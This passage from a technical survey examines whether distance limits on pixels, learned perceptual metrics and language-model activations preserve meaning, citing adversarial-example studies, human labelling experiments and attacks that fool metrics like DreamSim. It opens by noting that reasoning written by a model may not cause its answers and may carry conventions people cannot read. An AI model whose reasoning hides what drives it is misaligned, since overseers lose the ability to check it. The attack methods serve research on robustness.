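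Developers can also reward the properties they want from the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether the answer depends on the written steps and whether those steps lead an outside reader to the same answer. Rewarding only correct answers didn't ensure either. On some tasks, models improved about as much when they trained without writing any reasoning, so the steps may have contributed little to the improvement. Adding a reward for both properties improved both and preserved accuracy. Like the picture match, this reward tests what a message conveys, but the reader is another model, which might interpret conventions that a person wouldn't understand.

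## Pixel distance and handwritten digits that change class

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too faint for people to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Most work on them limits the size of the change with a norm bound, on the assumption that a small change preserves the picture's meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on handwritten digits, which people can easily identify.

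### Sensitivity and invariance

Let x be a picture that the classifier f labels correctly, and let O(x) be the label that people would give it. People may also reject a picture as unreadable. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example x* within a distance ε of x:

- In a sensitivity-based example, the classifier's answer changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that people's answer stays the same.
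- In an invariance-based example, people's answer changes to another valid label, so O(x*) ≠ O(x), but the classifier's answer stays the same: f(x*) = f(x).

The sensitivity-based definition uses the norm bound as a substitute for O, because nobody can ask people about every possible picture. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, which is more accurate but requires O to check.

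Protecting a classifier against sensitivity-based examples can make it vulnerable to invariance-based ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, describes a classifier that calls every picture a 3. Its answer never changes, so it misses every change of meaning. A more realistic example in the paper is a classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and the rest black. Most pixels in digit pictures are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so changing each by up to 0.4 rarely affects the result. But a person would see gray strokes appear on the black background and might read a 1 as a 4.

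A single classifier can have both faults. Jacobsen and colleagues consider points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier uses a point's length to decide which sphere it is on, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. These account for only 2 percent of a point's squared length on average, so the classifier is right on almost every random point. But adding a length of 0.83 or less in the ignored coordinates moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, since √(1² + 0.83²) = 1.3, without changing the classifier's answer. The classifier also places a point on the inner sphere if the point moves far enough into the ignored coordinates while staying on the outer sphere.

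### Small changes in many dimensions

The simplest classifier computes a score Σ wᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture, and compares it with a threshold. If each number can change by at most ε, the score can rise by at most

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

An attacker does this by raising every number with a positive weight and lowering every number with a negative one. The more numbers a picture has, the more these small contributions add up. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If every weight is 1/388 in size, the weights have an L2 length of 1. Changing each number by 4/255 (four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) can then move the score by 6.1. If the changes had random signs, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.016.

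Tramèr and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier can be vulnerable in this way. In their example, one number determines the true label, and d other numbers are each weakly correlated with it. These average 1/√d in one class and −1/√d in the other, with random variation of about 1. If d is 10,000, the averages are only 0.01 and −0.01, but together the numbers help predict the label. Shifting each number by 0.02 toward the other class gives them that class's averages. Shifts of about this size can make the classifier wrong almost every time, although they are far too small to change the true label.

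The L2 length of a change also grows with the number of dimensions. If each of the 150,528 numbers in the 224 by 224 picture changes by ε, the length is ε · √150,528, or about 388ε. That is 6.1 for a change of 4/255 and 24 for 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch in a photograph into a pineapple with a change of length 19, while a random change of the same length left the bird intact. A change of length 19 can shift a patch of 22 by 22 pixels by half the brightness range in every color. Spread evenly over the whole picture, the same length changes each number by about 12/255. An L2 limit loose enough to allow noise of 16/255 everywhere therefore also allows someone to replace a small object.

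An L-infinity limit of 16/255 would rule out the pineapple, which needs large changes to a few pixels, but it wouldn't rule out every change of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a pattern of that strength made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Some harmless changes are also large by either measure. For example, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 produces a change with an L2 length of 39, twice that of the pineapple.

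*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why every picture is so close to one that a network misclassifies. The paper studies the set of pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with 3,072 numbers each, one such set varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so it comes close to any given picture. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set was about 500 when the set had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072.

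Across 18 networks, those harder to fool had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250. Part of this relationship probably comes from the method. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, the noise needs little adjustment, so the samples stay nearly as varied as the noise. The number of dimensions is then partly a measure of how easy the network is to fool, which is what it is supposed to explain.

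Using the same search on CLIP, the network that matches images with text, Salvatore and colleagues found pictures that look like noise but have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with such short descriptions, so a rule requiring 0.6 would accept the noise and reject most real photographs.

### Digits that people read differently

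Tramèr and colleagues ran their main experiment on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. At the time, it was the only image task with classifiers that resisted fairly large changes.

The search starts with a test digit, such as an 8. A program takes training pictures of other digits, rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants and resizes them, and picks the result closest to the test digit. For the L0 norm, the program marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters and tries every combination of clusters, because changing one cluster is often enough to turn one digit into another. A generative network scores how much each candidate looks like a real digit. The successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For L-infinity, the program chooses a suitable target digit and moves every pixel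 toward it by up to 0.3 or 0.4.

The program altered 100 test digits under each limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of these people gave the digit the same new label.

| Limit on the change | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
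|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 percent agreed on each of the other two, so untidy handwriting doesn't explain these results. The gap between 37 and 88 percent shows that a weak search can make a limit seem much stricter than it is.

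Tramèr and colleagues next gave the successfully altered digits to several classifiers. An ordinary network agreed with people's new reading of 33 percent of the digits altered by up to 0.3 and 51 percent of those altered by up to 0.4. Adversarial training adds altered pictures to the training data under their original labels. A network trained this way to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed with people on 0 and 16 percent, respectively. These percentages come from only a few dozen digits, but in a separate series of networks, training against larger changes led to less agreement with people, and even training against changes of 0.1 or less made a network agree with people less often than an ordinary one did.

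They also tested a certified classifier, which has a mathematical proof that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct answer on at least 87 percent of the test digits. On 100 digits altered by the program within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only about 60 percent of the time (the paper gives both 60 and 63). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. People had changed their reading of 37 percent of the program's digits and 88 percent of the handmade ones, so the classifier was right on almost exactly the digits whose meaning had stayed the same. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the picture has become a different digit.

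Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST contains only centered, straightened digits, on which crude clues work. One such clue is the number of bright pixels, which tends to be high for an 8. A change of 0.4 doesn't necessarily alter these clues. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

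### A distance aligned with human labels

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different label. Pixel norms don't meet this condition. Suppose a 1 is a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels high. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, a change with an L2 length of 6.3, but the digit is still a 1. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' pictures, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, a change with an L2 length of at most 4.5. Any L2 limit that allows the 1 to move sideways therefore also allows the 3 to become a 5.

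When a distance isn't aligned, no choice of limit solves the problem. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest picture with a different label, and suppose some picture with the same label as x is farther away. A classifier that keeps its answer only within ε* may get the farther picture wrong, but if it keeps its answer beyond ε*, it gets the differently labeled picture wrong.

They then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two parts:

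- Given an aligned distance, store one labeled example of each class, which for digits means ten pictures. To classify a new picture, find the closest stored example. If the new picture is a 7, the stored 7 must be closer than any other stored digit, so the answer is always right.
- Given a perfect classifier, let the distance between two pictures be 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. This distance is aligned.

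The result doesn't rule out an aligned distance. Classifiers are nearly perfect on ordinary handwritten digits, so the second construction gives a nearly aligned distance for them. But the distance is wrong wherever the classifier is wrong, and an attacker can search for such pictures. An aligned distance also captures only differences in the labels it was built for, so one built for digits treats a neat 7 and a barely legible 7 as identical.

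A closeness constraint can work without alignment, as long as every picture within the limit has the same label as the original. This requires a limit smaller than ε* for every picture, but the constraint can exclude other pictures with the same label. Even a pixel norm can do this if the limit is tight enough, though it will also forbid harmless changes such as the shifted stroke. A developer might also accept a guarantee that holds for 99 percent of pictures, or only for random changes. The theorem doesn't rule out any of these options, or distances fitted to human judgments that are imperfect but better than pixel norms.

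### Do smaller limits preserve labels?

Most research on adversarial examples uses limits well below 0.4. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared the usual L-infinity limits with the smallest distance between any two training pictures from different classes.

| Pictures | Usual limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
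| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every picture correctly and gives the same label after any change of up to r. This classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. A picture that changes by up to r is still at least r from every other class, so its own class remains the nearest, apart from ties.

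This shows that accuracy doesn't have to conflict with resistance to small changes, but not that people's labels survive those changes. Tramèr and colleagues' limit of 0.3 is below half of the MNIST distance, which is 0.37, yet people changed their reading of 21 percent of the digits. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between pictures in the collection. A given 3 may be much closer to some other picture that a person would read as a 5 than to any 5 in the collection. The usual MNIST limit of 0.1 looks safer, because a white stroke keeps a brightness of at least 0.9 and a new stroke on a black background can't exceed 0.1.

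The usual limit on pixel changes for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) considers changes of this size imperceptible. It reports that changes of 16/255 at least partially alter the apparent class of some pictures, and that 32/255 often alters it completely. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked the 8/255 limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They attacked the most robust network they could train, which still classified 7,371 of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the other 2,629.

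Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of these pictures, about 7 percent of the full test set, no longer fit their original label. For 39 percent of the 727, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognizable picture of something else. There were only three raters, all from the research team, and some of the photographs were hard to recognize even before the attack because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. But the raters' accuracy was about 25 percent lower on the altered pictures than on the originals.

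*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two examples of images that misled people after pixel changes of at most 8/255. A lecture audience mostly classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the attacked network had. The audience had only a few answers to choose from, which makes such mistakes easier.

Fort mainly discusses a programming error in another group's attack on a weaker network that used the same defense against adversarial examples. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and could rise to 160/255. As with a trust region in reinforcement learning, limiting each step did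 not keep the total within the same limit.

Other evidence supports the usual assumption. For *INFACT* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, three people checked 200 videos with added adversarial noise and judged by majority vote that the correct answer had stayed the same in 99.5 percent of cases. How often a small change alters the meaning seems to depend on the network being attacked. Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on robustly trained networks tend to make a picture look like another class, whereas those on ordinary networks tend to add what looks like noise.

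### Directed changes and generated images

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured this difference in people. Participants saw 224 by 224 pixel photographs for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal each contained. Random changes with an L2 length of up to 30 had little effect on their answers, and so did changes designed to fool an ordinary network. When a robustly trained network guided changes of the same length, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. Guided changes could also steer people to a chosen animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in a real photograph of that animal, up to the same length, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to the results.

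A length of 30 corresponds to about 20/255 per number, so people could notice many of these changes. Much smaller changes can still influence people's choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. Averaged over per-number limits from 2/255 to 16/255, their choices favored, by about 4 to 6 percentage points, the version that the networks rated higher for that class. This slight bias does not amount to a change of label.

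Whether people notice a change is separate from whether it alters the meaning. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people looking for altered pictures identified 42 percent of those changed by up to 16/255 and 27 percent of those changed by up to 8/255. Visible noise can leave a picture's subject clear, while the house that looked like a road had changed by no more than 8/255.

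The boundary between two meanings can also be blurry. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 handwritten digits to which networks gave uncertain or conflicting labels, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, who disagreed noticeably about more than half of the digits. For such a digit, O(x) has no single value, and a constraint can at most preserve the mix of answers people give.

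Tests with random noise would overstate the safety of a limit on how far a generative model may move from an original photograph. If training rewards certain changes, it steers the model toward them, which random noise does not. An L2 limit of 30 would pass such a test, even though directed changes of that size can alter most people's answers. A model that generates realistic pictures has probably also learned which changes people find meaningful, much as a robustly trained network has. Developers should test a limit with directed changes, at the resolution they plan to use, and ask people what the resulting images show.

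Limiting the change in each pixel value to a few brightness steps would probably keep most photographs recognizable as the same thing, but it would also prevent most useful editing, such as moving an object or brightening a dark room. A looser limit permits both useful and harmful changes. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robustly trained network to make the correct class of a picture easier to recognize, and people's accuracy rose as the L2 limit on the changes increased. Gaziv and colleagues used the same kind of network and limit to make people see the wrong animal.

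## Learned perceptual metrics for images

Blurring a photograph changes its pixel values only slightly, but people see the blur at once. Learned perceptual metrics are designed to correct such mismatches. They compare a neural network's internal representations of two images, and the comparison is fitted to human judgments. Tramèr and colleagues' proof implies that a metric that made no mistakes about labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so every real metric makes some. How well a metric works as a closeness constraint depends on where its mistakes are and whether an optimizer can find them.

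### How LPIPS compares two pictures

The most widely used of these metrics is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Despite its name it is a distance, so identical pictures score 0. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it on existing image classifiers such as AlexNet. Each layer of AlexNet that LPIPS uses divides a picture into a grid of locations and computes a vector of activations at each one. Every entry in the vector, called a channel, responds to a particular kind of pattern. The calculation has four steps:

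1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations at five layers.
2. Scale the vector at each location to a length of 1.
3. At each location, subtract one picture's vector from the other's, multiply each entry by a weight for its channel, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over the locations in each layer, then add up the five layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖₂²

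where aₗₚ and a′ₗₚ are the scaled vectors at location p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of locations, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (3, 4) in one picture and (4, 3) in the other. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With both weights at 1, this location contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second weight is 0.5, it contributes 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

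The weights are fitted to people's answers in a two-choice test. A person sees a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions of it, and picks the version closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of these judgments, on distortions that included blur, noise, shifts, compression and typical errors of image-processing networks. During training, a small extra network turned the two LPIPS distances into a predicted probability of each choice, and the weights were adjusted to make these predictions fit the answers. AlexNet stayed fixed, so training adjusted only 1,152 channel weights, none of which could become negative. About half of the weights ended at zero, but the share was 80 percent in the first layer and 28 percent in the last.

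### DreamSim and its human data

Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to keep people from judging by content. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed *DreamSim* to also reflect differences in pose, layout, shape and the number of objects. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 100,000 sets of a reference picture and two variations, all three from the same prompt. Online workers chose the variation that was more like the reference. Over ten rounds of voting, the researchers discarded every set on which workers disagreed. The remaining 20,019 sets, with about seven votes each, form the NIGHTS dataset.

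DreamSim joins the embeddings from three networks into one vector: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) and DINO (trained on images without labels). The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned less than 1 percent of the networks' weights on NIGHTS, aiming to make the variation people chose closer to the reference than the other variation by at least 0.05. Unlike LPIPS, which compares images location by location, DreamSim compares one vector per image.

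### Agreement with people

The table shows how often several metrics made the same choice as people, where guessing would score 50 percent. SSIM, the structural similarity index from 2004, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches and averages the results. The robust CLIP metric comes from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025).

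| Metric | Distorted patches | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DreamSim | similar to LPIPS | 96.2% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | scored differently | 95.3% |
| People | 73.9% | 100%, by selection |

People score only 73.9 percent on the patches because they often disagree. If a share p of people prefer one version, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a four-to-one split, that is 0.68, while a metric that always matched the majority choice would score 0.8. A metric could therefore score higher than people do. LPIPS closes about three fifths of the gap between pixel norms and the human score. Most of its advantage over pixel norms comes from AlexNet's training as a classifier. AlexNet scored 68.9 percent with all channel weights equal, while a network with random weights scored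 64.3 percent.

People agree perfectly on NIGHTS only because Fu and colleagues removed every set on which they disagreed. In the second round of voting, about a fifth of the valid votes contradicted the first vote. DreamSim's score of 96.2 percent therefore applies to clear cases and is weak evidence of how it would perform on the four fifths of sets that the researchers discarded.

### Appearance and content

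High agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS is also weak evidence that a metric captures meaning, because the three images in each set come from the same prompt and nearly always show the same kind of thing. Fu and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS improved agreement on distorted patches but reduced it on THINGS, where people pick the odd one out of three objects, mostly by category. They conclude that people making a quick judgment attend more to visible differences than to category.

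Croce and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They classified pictures as safe or unsafe by giving each the label of the most similar picture in a labeled collection. Tuning their robust CLIP metric on NIGHTS raised its agreement with people's judgments of visual similarity in that dataset from 90.6 to 95.3 percent, but made it worse at distinguishing content. The share of unsafe pictures it classified correctly fell from 92.2 to 85.0 percent, and the share of safe pictures fell from 88.6 to 78.4 percent.

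A limit on DreamSim distance may therefore restrict edits that preserve an image's content while allowing edits that change it. DreamSim's similarity rankings depend heavily on color and shading, which can change without altering the content. Changing the 30 on a speed sign to an 80 would leave the color, layout and pose the same, and nothing in the NIGHTS data would train the metric to give that edit much weight.

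The two-choice test also establishes only an order, but a closeness constraint needs a cutoff. A metric can rank every pair correctly without there being a single distance at which meaning changes. Both groups ran a second test in which people saw pictures for a second or less and decided whether they were identical. That test can help set a cutoff for visible changes, but most visible changes don't alter what a picture shows.

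### Small changes that mislead the metric

Since a learned metric is a network, small changes to a picture can greatly change the score. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255, in pictures from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Nearly all the altered pictures had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from their originals. According to earlier research cited in the paper, people can see the difference between two pictures at that distance, but the paper describes these changes as nearly imperceptible. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows the same fault in DreamSim, where altered pictures can look identical to their originals but score as far from them as pictures of something else.

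Croce and colleagues measured how such changes affect DreamSim's choices. When they altered the reference picture by at most 4/255 per pixel value, agreement on NIGHTS fell from 96.2 to 0.5 percent. This is much worse than guessing, because the changes reversed almost every choice.

For a closeness constraint, underestimating a distance is more serious than overestimating it, because an underestimate lets a harmful edit through while an overestimate only blocks a harmless one. Croce and colleagues also found underestimates when they altered unsafe pictures by at most 8/255, which left them visibly unsafe. DreamSim matched 95.6 percent of the pictures to unsafe ones before the alteration but only 5.4 percent afterward, when it placed 84 percent closest to a safe picture.

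### Three repairs

R-LPIPS keeps the LPIPS formula but fits the channel weights to patches that include adversarial changes, which makes it slightly more robust. In Ghazanfari and colleagues' test, changing one distorted patch by up to 8/255 cut average agreement with people across six kinds of patches from 69.8 to 59.9 percent for LPIPS and from 69.2 to 62.4 percent for R-LPIPS. When Croce and colleagues altered the original patch instead, by at most 4/255, R-LPIPS agreed with people only 7 percent of the time. LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one whose sensitivity has a mathematical limit. That network first learns to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings, then trains on NIGHTS.

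Croce and colleagues instead fine-tuned CLIP to keep its embedding of a slightly altered image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered image. This is itself a closeness constraint in latent space. The table shows their results on NIGHTS. For LipSim, it uses the more robust of two versions tuned on NIGHTS.

| Metric | Unaltered | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to L2 length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
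| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Making a metric resistant to small changes often lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures, as it did for LipSim. It raised accuracy for CLIP, where the ordinary version of the same network scored only 87.2 percent before tuning. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses patterns that people don't see and leaves those that carry meaning. The robust metric still recognized 75 percent of the altered unsafe pictures, and 79 percent after tuning on NIGHTS.

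The repair is far from complete, since changes of up to 4/255 to small distorted patches still cut the tuned metric's agreement from 74.9 to 30.2 percent. Croce and colleagues probably scored the answers differently from R-LPIPS's developers, because they report 72.8 percent for R-LPIPS on these patches, while the developers' figures average 69.2. The 74.9 percent therefore doesn't show that the tuned metric outperforms people. All these results under attack are upper bounds, because a better search might find more damaging changes, though Croce and colleagues found that longer searches made little difference.

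### What a Lipschitz certificate guarantees

LipSim's guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone searches. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves farther than its input. LipSim's network f has this property for the L2 norm, and its embeddings have length 1. For any two pictures x and y and any change δ, Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The distance is 1 minus the product f(x) · f(y), so the left side equals the absolute value of (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y). Since f(y) has length 1, this is at most the length of f(x + δ) − f(x), which is at most ‖δ‖₂. If two images are 0.6 apart, a change of length 0.1 to one of them keeps the distance between 0.5 and 0.7.

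For a choice between variations x₀ and x₁, let M be the gap between their distances from the reference. No change to the reference can reverse the choice if it is shorter than

M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

With distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and embeddings 0.5 apart, this certified radius is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It can never exceed 1, because M is the dot product of f(x), which has length 1, and the difference between the two embeddings. LipSim's 53.1 percent for changes of length 3 is therefore an experimental result, not a certified one. In a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by only 0.66/255.

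The certificate guarantees that the metric is stable, but not that its distances match human judgments of meaning. A network that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy the inequality, and its distance would always be zero. Stability can even conflict with meaning when a small change matters. For unit-length embeddings, d(x, x + δ) is half the squared distance between them, so it is at most ½ · ‖δ‖₂². Suppose erasing a one-pixel gray decimal point from a grayscale scan of a price list gives ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5. The certificate then guarantees a distance of at most 0.125 between the two scans, although a price is now wrong.

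### Textures and personal rankings

Even without an attacker, the right distance metric depends on what the comparison is for. Two crops from a photograph of a pebble beach show the same texture, although no pebble is in the same place. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026) used such crops to test the metrics. For each of nine textures, it measured the average distance between 10,000 pairs of real crops, then between real crops and imitations made by three methods. A metric that matches people's sense of texture should give the real pairs the smallest average distance. DreamSim did so for seven of the nine textures and LPIPS for none, although many of the differences were small.

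LPIPS does poorly on textures because it compares matching locations. That comparison is useful for restoring a damaged photograph of a particular beach, where each pebble has a correct place. DreamSim suits textures better, but no single cutoff works for all of them. Two real crops of grass were 0.198 apart on average, while real cloth and its least accurate imitation were 0.131 apart. A limit of 0.15 would usually reject the real grass and accept the imitation cloth.

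*CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) adapted LPIPS to one task. Twenty people each tried to reproduce ten target pictures by repeatedly rewriting a prompt for an image generator, then ranked their ten attempts at each target by similarity to it. The researchers changed only the weights LPIPS uses to combine its network's features. The correlation between the metric's rankings and people's rose from 0.43 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

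This supports fitting a metric to its task, but there is less evidence about individual viewers. Trinh and colleagues trained one metric for all 20 people, so it learned their average preferences and couldn't account for one person caring about color and another about shape. They also acknowledge they haven't directly tested whether the new weights work on unseen pictures. If viewers differ as much as they suspect, a single limit will be too loose for some and too strict for others.

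### Metrics as targets and limits of an optimizer

All the agreement scores on unaltered pictures are averages over differences that researchers chose in advance, but an optimizer is not restricted to those differences. Croce and colleagues began with a plain gray picture and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a given photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise that the metric rated as very similar to the photograph, while robust CLIP yielded a recognizable version of the scene. Robust training therefore helps when the metric is the optimizer's target as well as when someone disturbs a finished picture.

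Adding statistics to a texture model doesn't necessarily stop it from missing visible differences. Zhao and Simoncelli searched for pictures that one texture model treats as identical to an original but another treats as very different. A widely used older model describes a texture by 176,640 statistics, more than three times the number of values in a 128-by-128-pixel color picture. The search still found pictures full of harsh, fine-grained noise that this model treats as identical to the original. When the researchers added a statistic for fine detail, the noise disappeared, but the search then produced patches of stripes in some textures and shifts in brightness in others. Their own model, which has only 512 statistics, also treats some visibly marked pictures as identical to the original, though the marks are different.

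Making a perceptual metric more stable can also make it a looser limit on image changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to withstand any change within a certain LPIPS distance. Under the strongest attack, the better classifier's accuracy was 9.8 percent when changes were limited to an LPIPS distance of 0.5, and 0.2 percent when they were limited to a distance of 0.5 in R-LPIPS, the more stable metric. The two metrics have different scales, so 0.5 may be a looser limit in R-LPIPS. The researchers describe the changes as invisible to people. If so, a metric of human perception should allow them, but the limit then doesn't protect another network that later has to interpret the picture.

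People can also exploit a metric's errors without intending to. Trinh and colleagues warn that users who revise a prompt to improve a similarity score may produce an image that looks less like the target.

One remedy is to restrict the search to realistic pictures. Fu and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from their embeddings, and DreamSim preserved colors, shapes and content better than the networks it was built from. When they used it to guide an image generator, the results had higher quality and resembled the target in content and appearance. A generator rules out noise, but it can still produce a convincing photograph with the wrong number on a speed sign if the metric gives that detail little weight.

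## Distance between activations inside a language model

Developers can limit how far a language model's activations move from those of a reference model on the same text. This limit bounds semantic drift only if small changes in activations always lead to small changes in what the model writes. To test this, researchers have shifted a trained model's activations by a known distance and measured how its next-token probabilities changed.

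### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Much of the evidence comes from research on sparse autoencoders, the networks that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used to find features linked to misalignment. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction dⱼ stands for one feature, zⱼ is the strength of that feature (zero for most features), and b is a constant vector. In the standard version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimizes the average of

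‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes the squared L2 distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it is a closeness constraint in latent space. The second term discourages using many features at once.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

Wes Gurnee tested in 2024 whether this closeness also preserves a model's predictions. The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries, and autoencoders with about 24,600 directions. One layer at a time, Gurnee replaced the activations for 2 million tokens of web text with their reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points as far from the activations as the reconstructions were. Gurnee then measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities, averaged over the original ones.

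In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did and raised the prediction loss 2 to 4 times as much. For the outputs of the attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it didn't come from errors that build up over a text. It also remained after correcting for the length of the reconstructions, which the λ term tends to make too short.

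Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) repeated the test and confirmed the gap, but they argue that random points are an unfair comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random step mostly goes in directions the model hardly uses. Suppose the later layers respond to only 50 of the 768 dimensions. On average, a random step has 50/768, or 6.5 percent, of its squared length in those dimensions. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a step of the same length that stays within the 50 dimensions would produce about 15 times as much KL divergence.

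Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had tried a more realistic comparison, a step toward the activation from an unrelated text. GPT-2 responded to such steps at shorter distances than to steps toward random points, even random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But a step from x toward another activation y leads to

(1 − α) · x + α · y

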